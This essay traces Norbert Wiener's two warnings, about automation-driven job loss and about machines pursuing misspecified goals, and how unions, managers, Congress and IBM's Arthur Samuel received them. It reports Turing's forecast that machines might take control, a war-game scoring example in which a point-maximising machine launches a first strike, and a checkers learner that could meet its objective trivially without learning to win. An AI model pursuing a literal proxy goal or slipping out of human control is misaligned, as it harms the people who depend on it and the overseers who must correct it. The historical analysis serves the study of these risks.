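# Cybernetics, automation and AI risk: how early warnings about machines were received, 1947 to 2026

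## What cybernetics was and what its founders warned about

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the name in 1947 from the Greek word for a steersman and introduced it to the public in a 1948 book. The field grew out of military research during the Second World War and drew in engineers, physiologists and social scientists.

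From the late 1940s Wiener also warned of two dangers from the machines that cybernetics made possible. Automatic factories might leave many people with no work that anyone would pay them to do. A machine able to make decisions might produce bad results by pursuing the goal its owners gave it, if that goal differed from what they wanted. Unions, economists and officials argued over the first danger in the 1950s and 1960s. The second drew less attention until after 2000, when writers on AI risk (severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control) returned to it.

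### Feedback

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using information about the results of an action to correct the next action. One of Wiener's examples in *Cybernetics* (1948) is the household thermostat. If someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, the heating comes on when a sensor reads below 20 and goes off when it reads above 20. Each action changes the next reading, so the process runs in a loop. The thermostat needs no information about an open window or a cold night, because it responds only to the difference between the set temperature and the measured one.

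Wiener also gave the algebra for a simple case. A motor multiplies the signal it receives by a factor A, and the system subtracts λ times the motor's output from the incoming signal. The output then equals the incoming signal multiplied by A/(1 + λA). If λ is 1 and A is 100, the output is 99 per cent of the incoming signal. If a heavy load halves A to 50, the output is still 98 per cent of the incoming signal, whereas without feedback it would fall by half. Engineers use feedback mainly for this steadiness under changing conditions. The main hazard is a correction that is too late or too strong. The system then overshoots, corrects back too far, and may swing more and more widely until it fails.

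Engineers knew much of this long before Wiener. Steam engines had feedback governors in the nineteenth century, as Pickering points out in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener came to the subject through anti-aircraft guns. In 1940 he volunteered for war research, and he worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device to help gunners hit bombers. Aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The shell could take up to 20 seconds to get there, according to an interview with the historian Peter Galison (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003).

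Extending the plane's course in a straight line fails to predict its position once the pilot starts to dodge, but there are limits on how he can dodge. Too sharp a turn will knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a frightened man tends to fall back on his training. Wiener reasoned that the flight path would therefore show statistical regularities. His predictor used these regularities and the plane's recent movements to compute the forecast with the smallest average squared error.

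The predictor did not work well enough to use. According to Najafi and Galison, its predictions were useful for only a couple of seconds, though officials who saw it found even that uncanny. Wiener reported that conditions in the field did not justify building special equipment to predict curved flight. The mathematics did prove useful for separating signals from noise.

Wiener kept a way of looking at people from the project. The pilot and the gunner were both parts of the system, and he could describe both as correcting their errors. If that was right, human feedback ought to break down as mechanical feedback does. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there was an illness in which a patient reaching for a pencil overshoots and goes into uncontrollable swings. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. Physicians called it purpose tremor, and it often accompanied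 injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

### Purpose in machines and animals

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow generalised the point in a short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which proposed that scientists could study purpose by watching what an object does, without reference to what it is made of or what it feels. In their strictest sense, behaviour is purposeful when the remaining distance from a goal controls it. A clock doesn't meet this definition because its hands are not heading for any final state, even though people build clocks for a purpose. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target does meet it, and so does a cat chasing a mouse. The cat also predicts, since it runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

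In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor of Brown University objected that the definition covered almost anything. By that definition, he argued, a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve could be said to have been aiming at midnight. His example is a good objection to the paper's looser wording, which called behaviour purposeful if an observer "may" interpret it as directed to a goal. It is a much weaker objection to the strict version, because the clock corrected no errors on its way to midnight. Wiener replied that, as objects of scientific study, humans do not differ from machines. The exchange did not settle the harder question of whether error correction captures everything people mean by intention.

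The part of this work that is useful for the later argument about AI is the modest claim that a machine can have a goal, in the strict sense, without a mind, and so can have the wrong goal without malice. A thermostat mounted directly above a radiator will hold the air there at 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold. It works perfectly, but it measures something different from what the household cares about.

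*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) observes that many people now take cybernetics to mean little more than feedback control. The original ambition was far wider. From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Foundation brought together about twenty people at a time in New York, among them mathematicians, brain scientists, psychologists and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, to see how widely the same ideas applied. Mead and Bateson urged Wiener to apply them to society's troubles. He declined, arguing that social conditions don't stay stable long enough to provide the statistics the mathematics needs. His caution is relevant to his own forecasts about work, since they were also forecasts about society.

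### The two warnings

Wiener thought he had a duty to tell the public what good or harm the new machines might do. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes the passage of his autobiography in which he resolved to give up wartime secrecy and speak about them as widely as he could.

Wiener based his warning about job losses on the cost of labour. He wrote that no wage on which a labourer with a shovel could live was low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm in this way, and he expected computers joined to sensors and motors to do the same to the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his book for general readers, Wiener (1950) put the cost of the largest computers at hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he estimated that a smaller one, good enough to run a factory, would cost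 a few thousand once manufacturers produced it in moderate numbers. He did not expect such machines in corner groceries or garages, because small businesses could not afford the capital cost and varied work would need new instructions for almost every job.

Wiener's warning also depends on a second claim, that the people machines displace will find no other work an employer will pay for. Once the change was complete, he wrote, a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". He offered much less support for this than for his claim that machines would take over existing tasks, and a critic could accept all his engineering and still reject the second claim.

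The warning about machine goals starts from the difficulty of saying what one wants. Wiener illustrated it with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. The wish comes true exactly as worded, but it had not occurred to the father to say that his son must not die for it. Wiener argued that a machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions just as literally. A machine that can learn avoids this, but it will not necessarily reach the decisions its owners would have made or would accept. A decade later, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) added that speed makes the problem worse, since people may be unable to step in before a fast machine has finished.

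The two warnings rest on different premises, so one can be wrong while the other holds. Cheap machines that do exactly what their owners intend could still put factory workers out of a job. A single, enormously expensive computer that planned a country's wars would be extremely dangerous if its definition of victory left out the survival of the population, even if everyone had work. Evidence that automation did not cause mass unemployment is therefore not evidence that machines will pursue the right goals, and a machine's misreading of its instructions is not evidence about wages.

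The two warnings are connected, though. Both assume that machines will become capable of work that now takes human judgement, and both are much weaker if that assumption is wrong. Cheap machines also give businesses a reason to hand over more decisions, which creates more chances for a badly stated goal to do harm.

Wiener had another worry, which readers sometimes confuse with the second warning. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he judged the machines of his day far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves, but he feared that a group of people would use them to control everyone else. In that case, the danger comes from the machines' owners getting exactly what they want. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes this passage as an early statement of concern about control through information and machinery.

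### The people in the argument

Wiener's circle included Rosenblueth, Bigelow, the mathematician John von Neumann, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose 1943 model of nerve cells is an ancestor of today's neural networks. The first AI researchers, among them John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, formed a rival school in the 1950s. They tried to reproduce reasoning with symbols and logic, and their approach displaced cybernetics within computer science. David Auerbach judges in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017) that the success of neural networks has since vindicated Wiener's side philosophically.

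Labour leaders wanted to protect their members' jobs. In the United States the most important were in the industrial unions of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), where Wiener made some early contacts. Keynesian economists, followers of the British economist John Maynard Keynes, held that employment depends largely on total spending, and that governments can raise spending when it falls short. Many advised American presidents in the 1960s.

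Today's AI risk researchers study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) divides their subject into an alignment problem (whether an AI system's behaviour serves human interests) and a control problem (whether people can still direct or stop it). The alignment problem is close to Wiener's second warning. In *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), Berberich and Diepold say that Wiener's 1960 paper described what researchers now call value alignment.

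### The economists' terms

Output per man-hour is production divided by the hours worked to produce it. A factory that makes 1,000 radios in 500 hours of labour has an output of 2 per man-hour. If new machinery lets it make the same 1,000 in 400 hours, output per man-hour rises to 2.5 and the factory needs a fifth less labour. But if lower prices raise sales to 1,250 radios, it needs 500 hours again and nobody has to leave. Higher productivity destroys jobs only when sales grow more slowly than productivity. Output per man-hour also gives a rough test of the job-loss warning, because it should be rising unusually fast if machines are replacing workers across the economy at a new pace.

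Technological unemployment is lasting unemployment caused by labour-saving technology. Suppose a telephone company installs automatic switching and dismisses 90 of its 100 operators. If they find other jobs within a few months, the machines have only moved them between jobs. It is technological unemployment if, years later, the economy still has too few jobs for people like them because of the machines. We can't tell which has happened from the layoffs at a single firm.

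Economists in the 1960s had two main explanations for high unemployment. The demand explanation was that total spending was growing too slowly. In a country with 5 per cent unemployment, output per man-hour might rise 3 per cent in a year while the number of people wanting work rises 1 per cent. If spending grows 4 per cent after inflation, unemployment stays at about 5 per cent. If it grows only 2 per cent and working hours per person do not change, unemployment climbs to nearly 7 per cent. Productivity growth is the same in both cases, so the natural remedy is a tax cut or more government spending.

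The structural explanation is that jobs exist but the unemployed cannot fill them. A laid-off coal miner in West Virginia cannot take a nursing post in Chicago without training and a move. Extra spending would then mostly raise nurses' pay, and the remedy is to retrain miners or help them relocate. Vacancies help to distinguish the two explanations, since a structural problem should leave many posts unfilled and a shortage of demand should leave few. Both explanations can be partly true. Wiener's warning, in its strongest form, is bleaker than either because it implies that many people could retrain only for jobs that a machine could do more cheaply.

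### Credibility

In this history, a claim has credibility with an audience when the audience treats it as a reason to act. An economist might change a forecast or spend a year on research, and a minister might draft a law or set up an inquiry. Polite agreement is not enough. Wiener's contacts in the CIO, for example, listened sympathetically but could take the matter no further. Action is not conclusive proof of credibility, since a government may pay for retraining because voters like it, whatever its economists think about machines.

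Credibility in this sense is also different from truth. In his introduction to a 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Steve Heims recalled that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues thought him an eccentric outside mathematics and were offended or embarrassed by his views, above all by his open refusal to do further military work. That refusal has no bearing on the price of a factory computer or on whether anyone can specify a goal completely. His colleagues may still have been right to doubt his forecasts, but they would have needed other reasons.

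## Wiener's warning about jobs and its first audiences, 1947 to 1955

Wiener's warning about jobs began with his engineering judgement that the automatic factory was on the horizon, which he recalled sharing with the engineer Vannevar Bush as early as 1940. By 1947 he thought that the parts existed and only needed to be put together, which a programme on the scale of wartime radar could do. A fast computer at the centre would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and control motors.

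Other technical people also forecast such a factory. In November 1946 the business magazine Fortune published "Machines Without Men", a plan for one by two young Canadians, J. J. Brown and E. W. Leaver. The historian David Noble notes in *Forces of Production* that they admitted it might cause waves of temporary unemployment. They expected retraining, higher wages and a working week of two or three days to deal with the problem. Wiener's economic conclusions were much darker than theirs.

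### From cheap machines to a slump

Wiener's argument depended on control computers becoming cheap, and he had reasons to expect this. Much of a computer's price in 1950 covered design, because nearly every machine was a new model. Each machine also contained many copies of the same components, so an order for a few dozen computers would justify mass-producing the parts. Programming, which he called "taping", would require a highly skilled specialist, but mostly only once per factory. He was too optimistic about programming. Noble quotes two process engineers who warned, after companies had begun putting computers into refineries, that complicated programs could bring large, unexpected costs.

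Wiener then called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and concluded that anyone who competes with it must accept a slave's terms. For example, a control machine might cost a factory $2,000 a year to own and run, and do the work of two men who earn $3,000 each. The men could keep their jobs only by accepting $1,000 each, which is too little to live on.

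This is correct, but only where people and machines compete for the same work. Wiener saw this, and in 1947 he called competition the key word of the argument. The two men in the example might move to work that machines cannot yet do. Wiener had already exempted small businesses, and he thought that farm labourers were partly protected and that skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had. To show that displaced workers would find nothing, he needed to show that these trades had too few openings, or that so many people would enter them that pay would collapse, but he offered no figures for either.

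Wiener's best support came from history. He argued that by 1950 a man who had only his physical strength to sell already had nothing worth buying, and could at most pick up the work that the bulldozer left behind. Yet most Americans had jobs in 1950. Machines had taken over much of the heavy labour, and people had moved into office and factory work that needed routine judgement. Wiener could answer that the new machines would take over routine judgement too, and that most people had nothing else to offer. That is a serious argument about the long run, but its strength depends on how much human work is routine, and he was guessing about that.

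Wiener expected the new tools to take ten to twenty years to become established in peacetime, which from 1950 means between 1960 and 1970. He thought a war with a major power such as Russia would cut this to less than five years. The army would take men out of the factories, and the government would pay for machines to replace them, much as it had paid for radar, which took about two years to reach the battlefield. After the war, manufacturers could buy the surplus equipment. Wiener conceded that the timing was largely an economic matter on which he was no expert. The linguist Mark Liberman later called his estimate a radical underestimate in Language Log's *AI panics*.

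The dates matter because the slump depends on how quickly the jobs disappear. Over fifty years, companies can cut repetitive factory jobs mostly by not replacing workers who retire. If the same jobs disappear in five years, millions lose their wages before other work appears, and shops and factories lose them as customers. Wiener predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke", and he thought it might ruin even the industries that had bought the machines.

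Wiener also assumed that the government would not intervene. He wrote that industrialists would insist new machinery was not the government's concern, take their profits and leave the public to deal with the damage. A reader who believed that governments could and would replace lost spending might accept all the layoffs he predicted but not the slump. Wiener's own remedy went much further than public spending. He wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling, and expected that reaching it would take a good deal of planning and struggle, but he did not describe how such a society would work.

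### The letter to Walter Reuther

Wiener took the warning to the unions first, since their members had the most to lose. He wrote in 1947 that union officials were well trained to handle disputes over pay and conditions but quite unprepared for larger questions about the future of labour. He blamed this on their circumstances, since most had gone straight from a workman's hard life to an administrator's, with no chance of a broader education. His contacts in the CIO shared his low opinion of the movement's leadership.

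In the spring of 1949 General Electric contacted Wiener twice. A man from its industrial controls department asked him for advice on servomechanisms, devices that use feedback to control a machine's movements, and invited him to give a talk. Another of its plants then asked him to lecture to its control engineers. Noble reports that Wiener refused both times, but realised that his silence would not stop others from talking. He approached a union researcher he knew and then an official of the typographers' union, without success. On 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers (UAW), a CIO union.

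Noble (1995) reprints the letter in *Progress without People*. Wiener wrote that a small, cheap computer connected to instruments and motors would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", giving the automatic car assembly line as an example. He predicted that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, and that if war came, large-scale industrial unemployment might follow within two years.

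Wiener asked Reuther to take the threat seriously enough to form a policy on it, and suggested two options. The union could help to produce the machines itself and put the profits into an organisation that served labour, or it could decide that the ideas should be suppressed. Wiener promised to support either policy without payment, and offered Reuther his technical advice and the relevant chapters of his next book. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably have to look for an industrial group with a liberal and honest labour policy, though he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of the results.

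Neither suggestion was very practical. A union that manufactured control computers would have been selling machines that could replace its own members, and its profits would not have helped displaced workers elsewhere unless the union shared them. As for suppression, Wiener himself pointed out that the ideas were "very much in the air" and that other people would act on them if he did not. The request for a policy was much more sensible, because a union that waited for the layoffs would have less to bargain with.

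Reuther telegraphed four days later that he was deeply interested and wanted to talk once the union had finished negotiating with Ford, and he asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit. It was the warmest reply Wiener had yet had from a union. The correspondence continued, and the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009) lists letters up to 1952. In one from early in the Korean War, Wiener warned that preparing for war gave a certain type of businessman and soldier the chance to get rid of the unions. The UAW neither went into the computer business nor tried to suppress the technology.

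Reuther had his own reasons for concern. The Ford executive Del Harder had coined the word "automation" in 1947, and Ford had set up a department for it. According to Noble, by October 1948 the department had approved about 500 devices costing $3 million, which Ford expected to raise production by a fifth and eliminate 1,000 jobs. That was $3,000 per job, roughly a year's pay for a car worker. Few of the devices used electronics and almost none used feedback, so they were not the machines Wiener was describing, but they showed that a company would spend heavily to replace labour long before it had a computer to run the factory.

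### The essay the New York Times did not print

Wiener nearly reached a far larger audience that same year, when The New York Times commissioned an essay from him on what the "ultimate machine age" would be like. According to io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*, the newspaper asked for two rewrites and never ran the piece. *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) lay in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until December 2012, when Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar working on the philosopher Karl Popper, found it. The Times printed long extracts in May 2013, with an article by its reporter John Markoff, *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (2013).

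The essay states the job-loss warning more harshly than the books do. Wiener wrote that the new machines could reduce the value of a routine factory worker until he was "not worth hiring at any price". He predicted an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty" if factories used the machines while continuing to value people as they did then. In a passage that Vice quotes, he wrote that even the happiest picture of people served by machines would not make up for the pains of the transition unless society was humane and intelligent about it. He also briefly gave his other warning, that a machine able to learn might defy its owners' wishes.

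Vice blames the missing essay on fumbling at the newspaper, and the evidence doesn't suggest that the press rejected Wiener's views. An editor who disliked the argument had no need to commission the essay or ask for further drafts. Other papers were willing to print his forecasts. On 18 August 1950, just before *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle ran a story, reprinted by Afflictor, on the premise that robots would ruin America if Russia did not. The story also included Wiener's view that wise use of the machines could give people leisure for culture.

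### A hearing from managers

Businessmen welcomed Wiener more warmly than he had expected. In 1950 he was guest of honour at a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management, where he repeated his warning about war and unemployment. Time reported that people had often dismissed him as an alarmist, but that nobody at the dinner laughed.

A vice president of Remington Rand, the company that made the UNIVAC computer, said it could calculate the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, but he did not say how many clerks it would replace. He was confident that his company had created no Frankenstein's monster, because people had always accepted new tools gradually, as they proved their worth. His argument is a reasonable objection to Wiener's peacetime dates, but it is less convincing against his wartime forecast, since radar had spread very quickly once a government was desperate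 for it. The vice president also had a commercial interest in computers, while Wiener had turned down General Electric's business.

Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, sided with Wiener and gave figures, which Wiener had not. He thought machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees and 16.5 per cent of white-collar staff. He expected them to replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years.

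Gulick's estimate provides a check on the comparison with the 1930s. The American labour force in 1950 was about 62 million, of whom a little over 3 million were unemployed. If all 7.5 million had lost their jobs at once and none had found another, unemployment would have risen to about 17 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933. Lost spending would have destroyed further jobs and might have pushed the rate higher. But unemployment would have been far lower if the losses had been spread over ten years and even half of the displaced had found new work. Even on a sympathetic expert's figures, then, a slump worse than that of the 1930s would have required serious problems besides automation.

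Meetings like this one made Wiener more hopeful about managers. In the 1954 edition of the book, he added that he had attended two large meetings with representatives of management and was delighted that many of them recognised the social dangers. He no longer felt as thoroughly pessimistic as he had in 1950. But he kept his forecast, including the ten to twenty years and the "pleasant joke", even though the Korean War had ended without bringing in the automatic factory and unemployment in 1953 had averaged only about 3 per cent. Korea was, however, a smaller war than the one he had in mind.

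Wiener may not have been solely responsible for the calmer tone. Heims, in his introduction to Wiener's book, regretted the loss of the first edition's bluntness and was not surprised that a publisher in the anti-communist atmosphere of 1954 would prefer less about the misuse of technology for profit. Wiener was less calm ten years later in *God and Golem*, where he described unemployment from automation as "no longer conjectural".

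According to Noble, General Motors forbade its executives to use the word "automation", partly because it had acquired bad connotations and partly because it drew attention to Ford.

### Diebold, the unions and Congress

John Diebold, a young graduate of Harvard Business School, did the most to make the word "automation" respectable. His book *Automation* (1952) presented the automatic factory as a problem for managers, and he soon founded a consulting firm to help them with it. Diebold shared Wiener's interest in feedback and computers but disagreed with him about how fast they would spread. He argued that a company could not simply attach automatic controls to an existing factory, because it usually had to redesign the product and the whole process first. A radio that workers assemble by hand from dozens of parts may be almost impossible for a machine to assemble, but quite easy once engineers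 have printed most of the circuit on a board.

This was a better objection than the Remington Rand man's appeal to history because it identified what would slow the machines down. Redesign takes years and requires scarce engineers, which gives managers and workers time to prepare. But the objection does not show that displaced workers will eventually find jobs, and Diebold, like the computer makers, earned his living from automation.

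Reuther had settled on a position between Wiener's two proposals. He would not fight automation, but he wanted his members to share the gains from it. He liked to tell a story about visiting Ford's new engine plant in Cleveland, where a manager asked how he was going to collect union dues from the machines. Reuther replied that he was more worried about how Ford would sell them cars. His reply relied on the same mechanism as Wiener's slump, in which workers who lose their wages to machines can no longer buy what the machines make. It also supported an argument that a union could use in pay negotiations, that wages had to rise with output.

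Other unions were less willing to accept automation. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, argues that the range of occupations a union represented determined whether it accepted automation or opposed it. That seems plausible for the UAW, since a union that represents many occupations can survive the loss of one more easily than a single-craft union can. Left-wing critics of Reuther's policy accused him of abandoning production-line workers for the sake of progress.

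The policy's main result was a version of the guaranteed wage. The UAW had wanted employers to guarantee workers a year's pay, but in June 1955 Ford agreed to a more modest plan. For every hour worked, it would pay five cents into a fund that topped up state unemployment benefit. Laid-off workers with enough service could receive about 60 to 65 per cent of their take-home pay for up to 26 weeks. General Motors accepted similar terms within days.

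The fund helped workers who were waiting for their plant to reopen, but did little for those whose jobs had gone for good. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in the magazine Dissent, noted that a fifth of the workers drawing unemployment compensation in early 1954 had used up their benefits after 26 weeks. Wiener deserves little of the credit for the fund, because the car industry had a long history of seasonal layoffs and the union would probably have sought such a guarantee even without computers. The fund addressed temporary job loss, a much milder problem than the one he had described to Reuther.

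The CIO also held a conference on automation in Washington in April 1955, largely to build pressure for a congressional inquiry. Diebold spoke there, but no one from industry did. The next month the journal Computers and Automation (1955) published the report of the UAW's committee on automation and an address by the Secretary of Labor.

Benjamin Fairless, chairman of U.S. Steel, publicly called fears of automation "just plain silly". Time's *Automation* article contrasted his speech with a warning from the previous day of "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression". Fairless pointed out that the number of telephone operators rose by 159,000, or 79 per cent, between 1940 and 1950, even as telephone companies installed more dial telephones. The number of accountants rose by 71 per cent in the same years, despite better office machines.

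His figures are good evidence that employment in a trade can grow while machines take over some of its tasks. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the 1940s began with high unemployment and ended in a boom that raised employment almost everywhere, and because dial telephones still left operators the calls that needed judgement. The unions' statistics had a similar weakness. Dissent's article reported that wages at General Electric fell from 47 to 36 per cent of the cost of its sales between 1947 and 1952. Without knowing how much sales grew, nobody can tell whether the company dismissed anyone.

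A subcommittee of Congress's joint economic committee held the hearings in October 1955, with Representative Wright Patman of Texas in the chair. Reuther told the members that automation could bring a four-day week, longer holidays and earlier retirement if the country handled it properly, but great harm if not. Company executives stressed the new jobs and the gradual pace. Diebold asked for a factual study, since nobody really knew how many workers automation had affected.

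By this time almost everyone in the argument agreed with Wiener that machines would take over routine judgement as well as muscle work, that some people would lose their jobs as a result, and that employers or the government owed them some help. Hardly anyone with power accepted his view that the average person might become unemployable, or that the answer lay outside the market.

The subcommittee's main recommendation was that government and business keep the economy prosperous, so that people who lost their jobs to machines could find others. It saw no need for broad legislation aimed at automation. This is a sound response to a temporary shortage of jobs, but it assumes that displaced workers can do the new work. Wiener had denied this, and the hearings produced no evidence that could settle the question.

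Employment figures from the mid-1950s supported the subcommittee's view. Oil refining was one of the industries where Wiener saw automatic control already at work. According to Noble, it employed 145,800 people in 1947 and 153,900 in 1957, as growing production made up for the labour saved. The first digital computer designed to control an industrial process did not start work until 1959, at a Texaco refinery in Texas. By 1964, employment in the industry had fallen to 113,900.

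## The warning about machine goals and the reply from IBM, 1950 to 1966

Congress held no hearings on Wiener's other warning, about machine goals. In the early 1950s people found it harder to imagine a machine trusted with important decisions than an automatic refinery, and the issue did not threaten the jobs of any union's members. The main argument began in 1960, when Wiener and Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, disagreed in the journal Science. Both relied on the same evidence, a program Samuel had written to play checkers (draughts).

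### Turing's broadcasts

The British mathematician Alan Turing had already made a more dramatic prediction in 1951, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme. He questioned the common claim that nobody can make a machine think. He expected thinking machines to overtake people fairly soon, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In another broadcast that year, he suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled.

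Unlike Wiener, Turing gave a reason to doubt that progress would stop at the human level. He did not explain why cleverer machines would end up in charge, though his talk contained part of an answer. A machine can be better than people at a task, as a calculator is at arithmetic, without having any control over them. But Turing also proposed to train a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and he expected it to start treating whatever had regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable. A machine trained like this could acquire goals that its teacher had never written down.

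### Wiener's 1960 paper

Wiener set out his argument most fully in a lecture to American scientists in Chicago in December 1959, which Science published the following May. He disputed the belief that people can always interfere with a machine and change its policy. He began with the opinion behind that belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. His argument had four steps.

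Wiener first argued that machines can surpass their designers at a task. He cited checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had written them. He did not claim that the programs were more intelligent than their programmers. A machine can outdo people at one job by being faster and more precise, without being cleverer in general.

The second step is that people may understand a machine's action too late to prevent it. Wiener accepted that people could probably work out the behaviour of any machine they built eventually. But if a machine acts within a second and an engineer needs a week to discover why, the explanation can only help with later actions. Learning makes the delay worse, because when a machine adjusts its own policy, its designer no longer sees many of the intermediate steps.

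Wiener then applied cybernetics to human control of machines, which is itself a feedback process and so needs timely information as well as the power to act. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his legs. Similarly, a working off switch does not help an operator who learns too late that he should have used it.

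Wiener's conclusion applies only to machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to step in. Before starting one, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People who can watch a machine and stop it in time can state what they want less precisely. The AI researcher Stuart Russell later emphasized Wiener's sentence about purpose.

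One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. Suppose the factory sells 100,000 bottles a week at 10 cents each and makes them for 6 cents each. The new controls double production to 200,000 a week, but sales stay the same. After six months the machinery has worked perfectly, but the owner has made a profit of $104,000 on the bottles he sold and spent $156,000 on 2.6 million that nobody will buy. He could have avoided the loss by programming the factory to maximise profit, or by counting his stock after a month, when the surplus had cost only $24,000.

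This is a good example of a badly chosen goal, but it doesn't illustrate speed well. Bottles take up space, and most owners would notice them before six months had passed and 2.6 million had piled up.

Wiener's other example, a machine that decides when to fire nuclear weapons, does not have this weakness. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number needed to teach it would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change in the meantime. It would have to learn from war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. Suppose the rules award 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and deduct 1 for each city lost. A first strike that destroys 30 bases and loses 50 cities scores 250, while keeping the peace scores 0, so a machine that maximises points will strike. Wiener feared this kind of victory, in which the machine wins on points but the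 nation does not survive.

The paper also makes a less convincing argument, which compares machines with slaves. Wiener wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. A clever Greek slave might well have come to dominate a dull Roman master, and Wiener thought that more capable machines brought Butler's catastrophe nearer in the same way. But the slave already had wishes of his own, and Wiener did not show that a machine would have any. His bottle factory example does not depend on machines having wishes.

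### How the checkers program learned

Samuel had worked on his checkers program in his spare time for years. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described how it chose its moves and how it improved. Checkers allows far too many games for a computer to examine them all, so the program looked ahead a limited number of moves, usually at least 3 and never more than 20. It then scored each position it reached by adding up features, such as the difference in the number of pieces and the freedom to move, each multiplied by a weight.

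The program worked backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +7 and −5, and another allows replies that lead to +3 and +4. The program would pick the second move, because its worst possible score is +3, compared with −5 for the first.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the first, rote learning, the program stored positions it had encountered, along with their scores. If it looked three moves ahead and found a stored position whose score already came from a three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

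The second kind of learning changed the weights. Samuel had the computer play both sides, which he called Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared the score it had given its previous position with the score it now obtained by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour should have had more weight. Alpha used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and regularly replaced the least useful. Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. In the first tests, Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won. After Alpha had lost three times, the program usually changed Alpha's weights drastically to get it out of a dead end.

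This is feedback in Wiener's sense, and it could oscillate as feedback systems often do. Samuel compared the swings in an early version to those of an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. After the program had played 28 games against itself, people called it a better than average player.

Samuel set by hand the rule that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent, instead of letting the program learn it. He noted that if he reversed the rule's sign, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. In a footnote he considered what might happen without such a rule. The program was designed to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones, and it could do that by counting the squares on the board. That number never changes, so the scores would always agree and the program would learn nothing about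 winning. Samuel had found a small, harmless case of the problem Wiener was describing, and he dealt with it by stating the goal better.

Samuel's program was weaker than its reputation. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, it became famous in 1962 for beating Robert Nealey, whom IBM's newsletter called a former Connecticut champion. Nealey did not win that title until 1966, and both sides made serious mistakes in the game. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Wiener had expected too much when he wrote that such programs might soon approach master level, but his argument depended only on a program being able to beat its author, as Samuel's did for a time.

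### Samuel's refutation

Samuel published his reply, which he called a refutation, in Science on 16 September 1960. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer has specified. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

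He agreed that people should put the right purpose into a machine. He wrote that anyone who wants a house at 70 degrees in the morning had better set the thermostat to 70, not 32. They could then sleep without worrying that a genie in the furnace controls would decide 32 was better.

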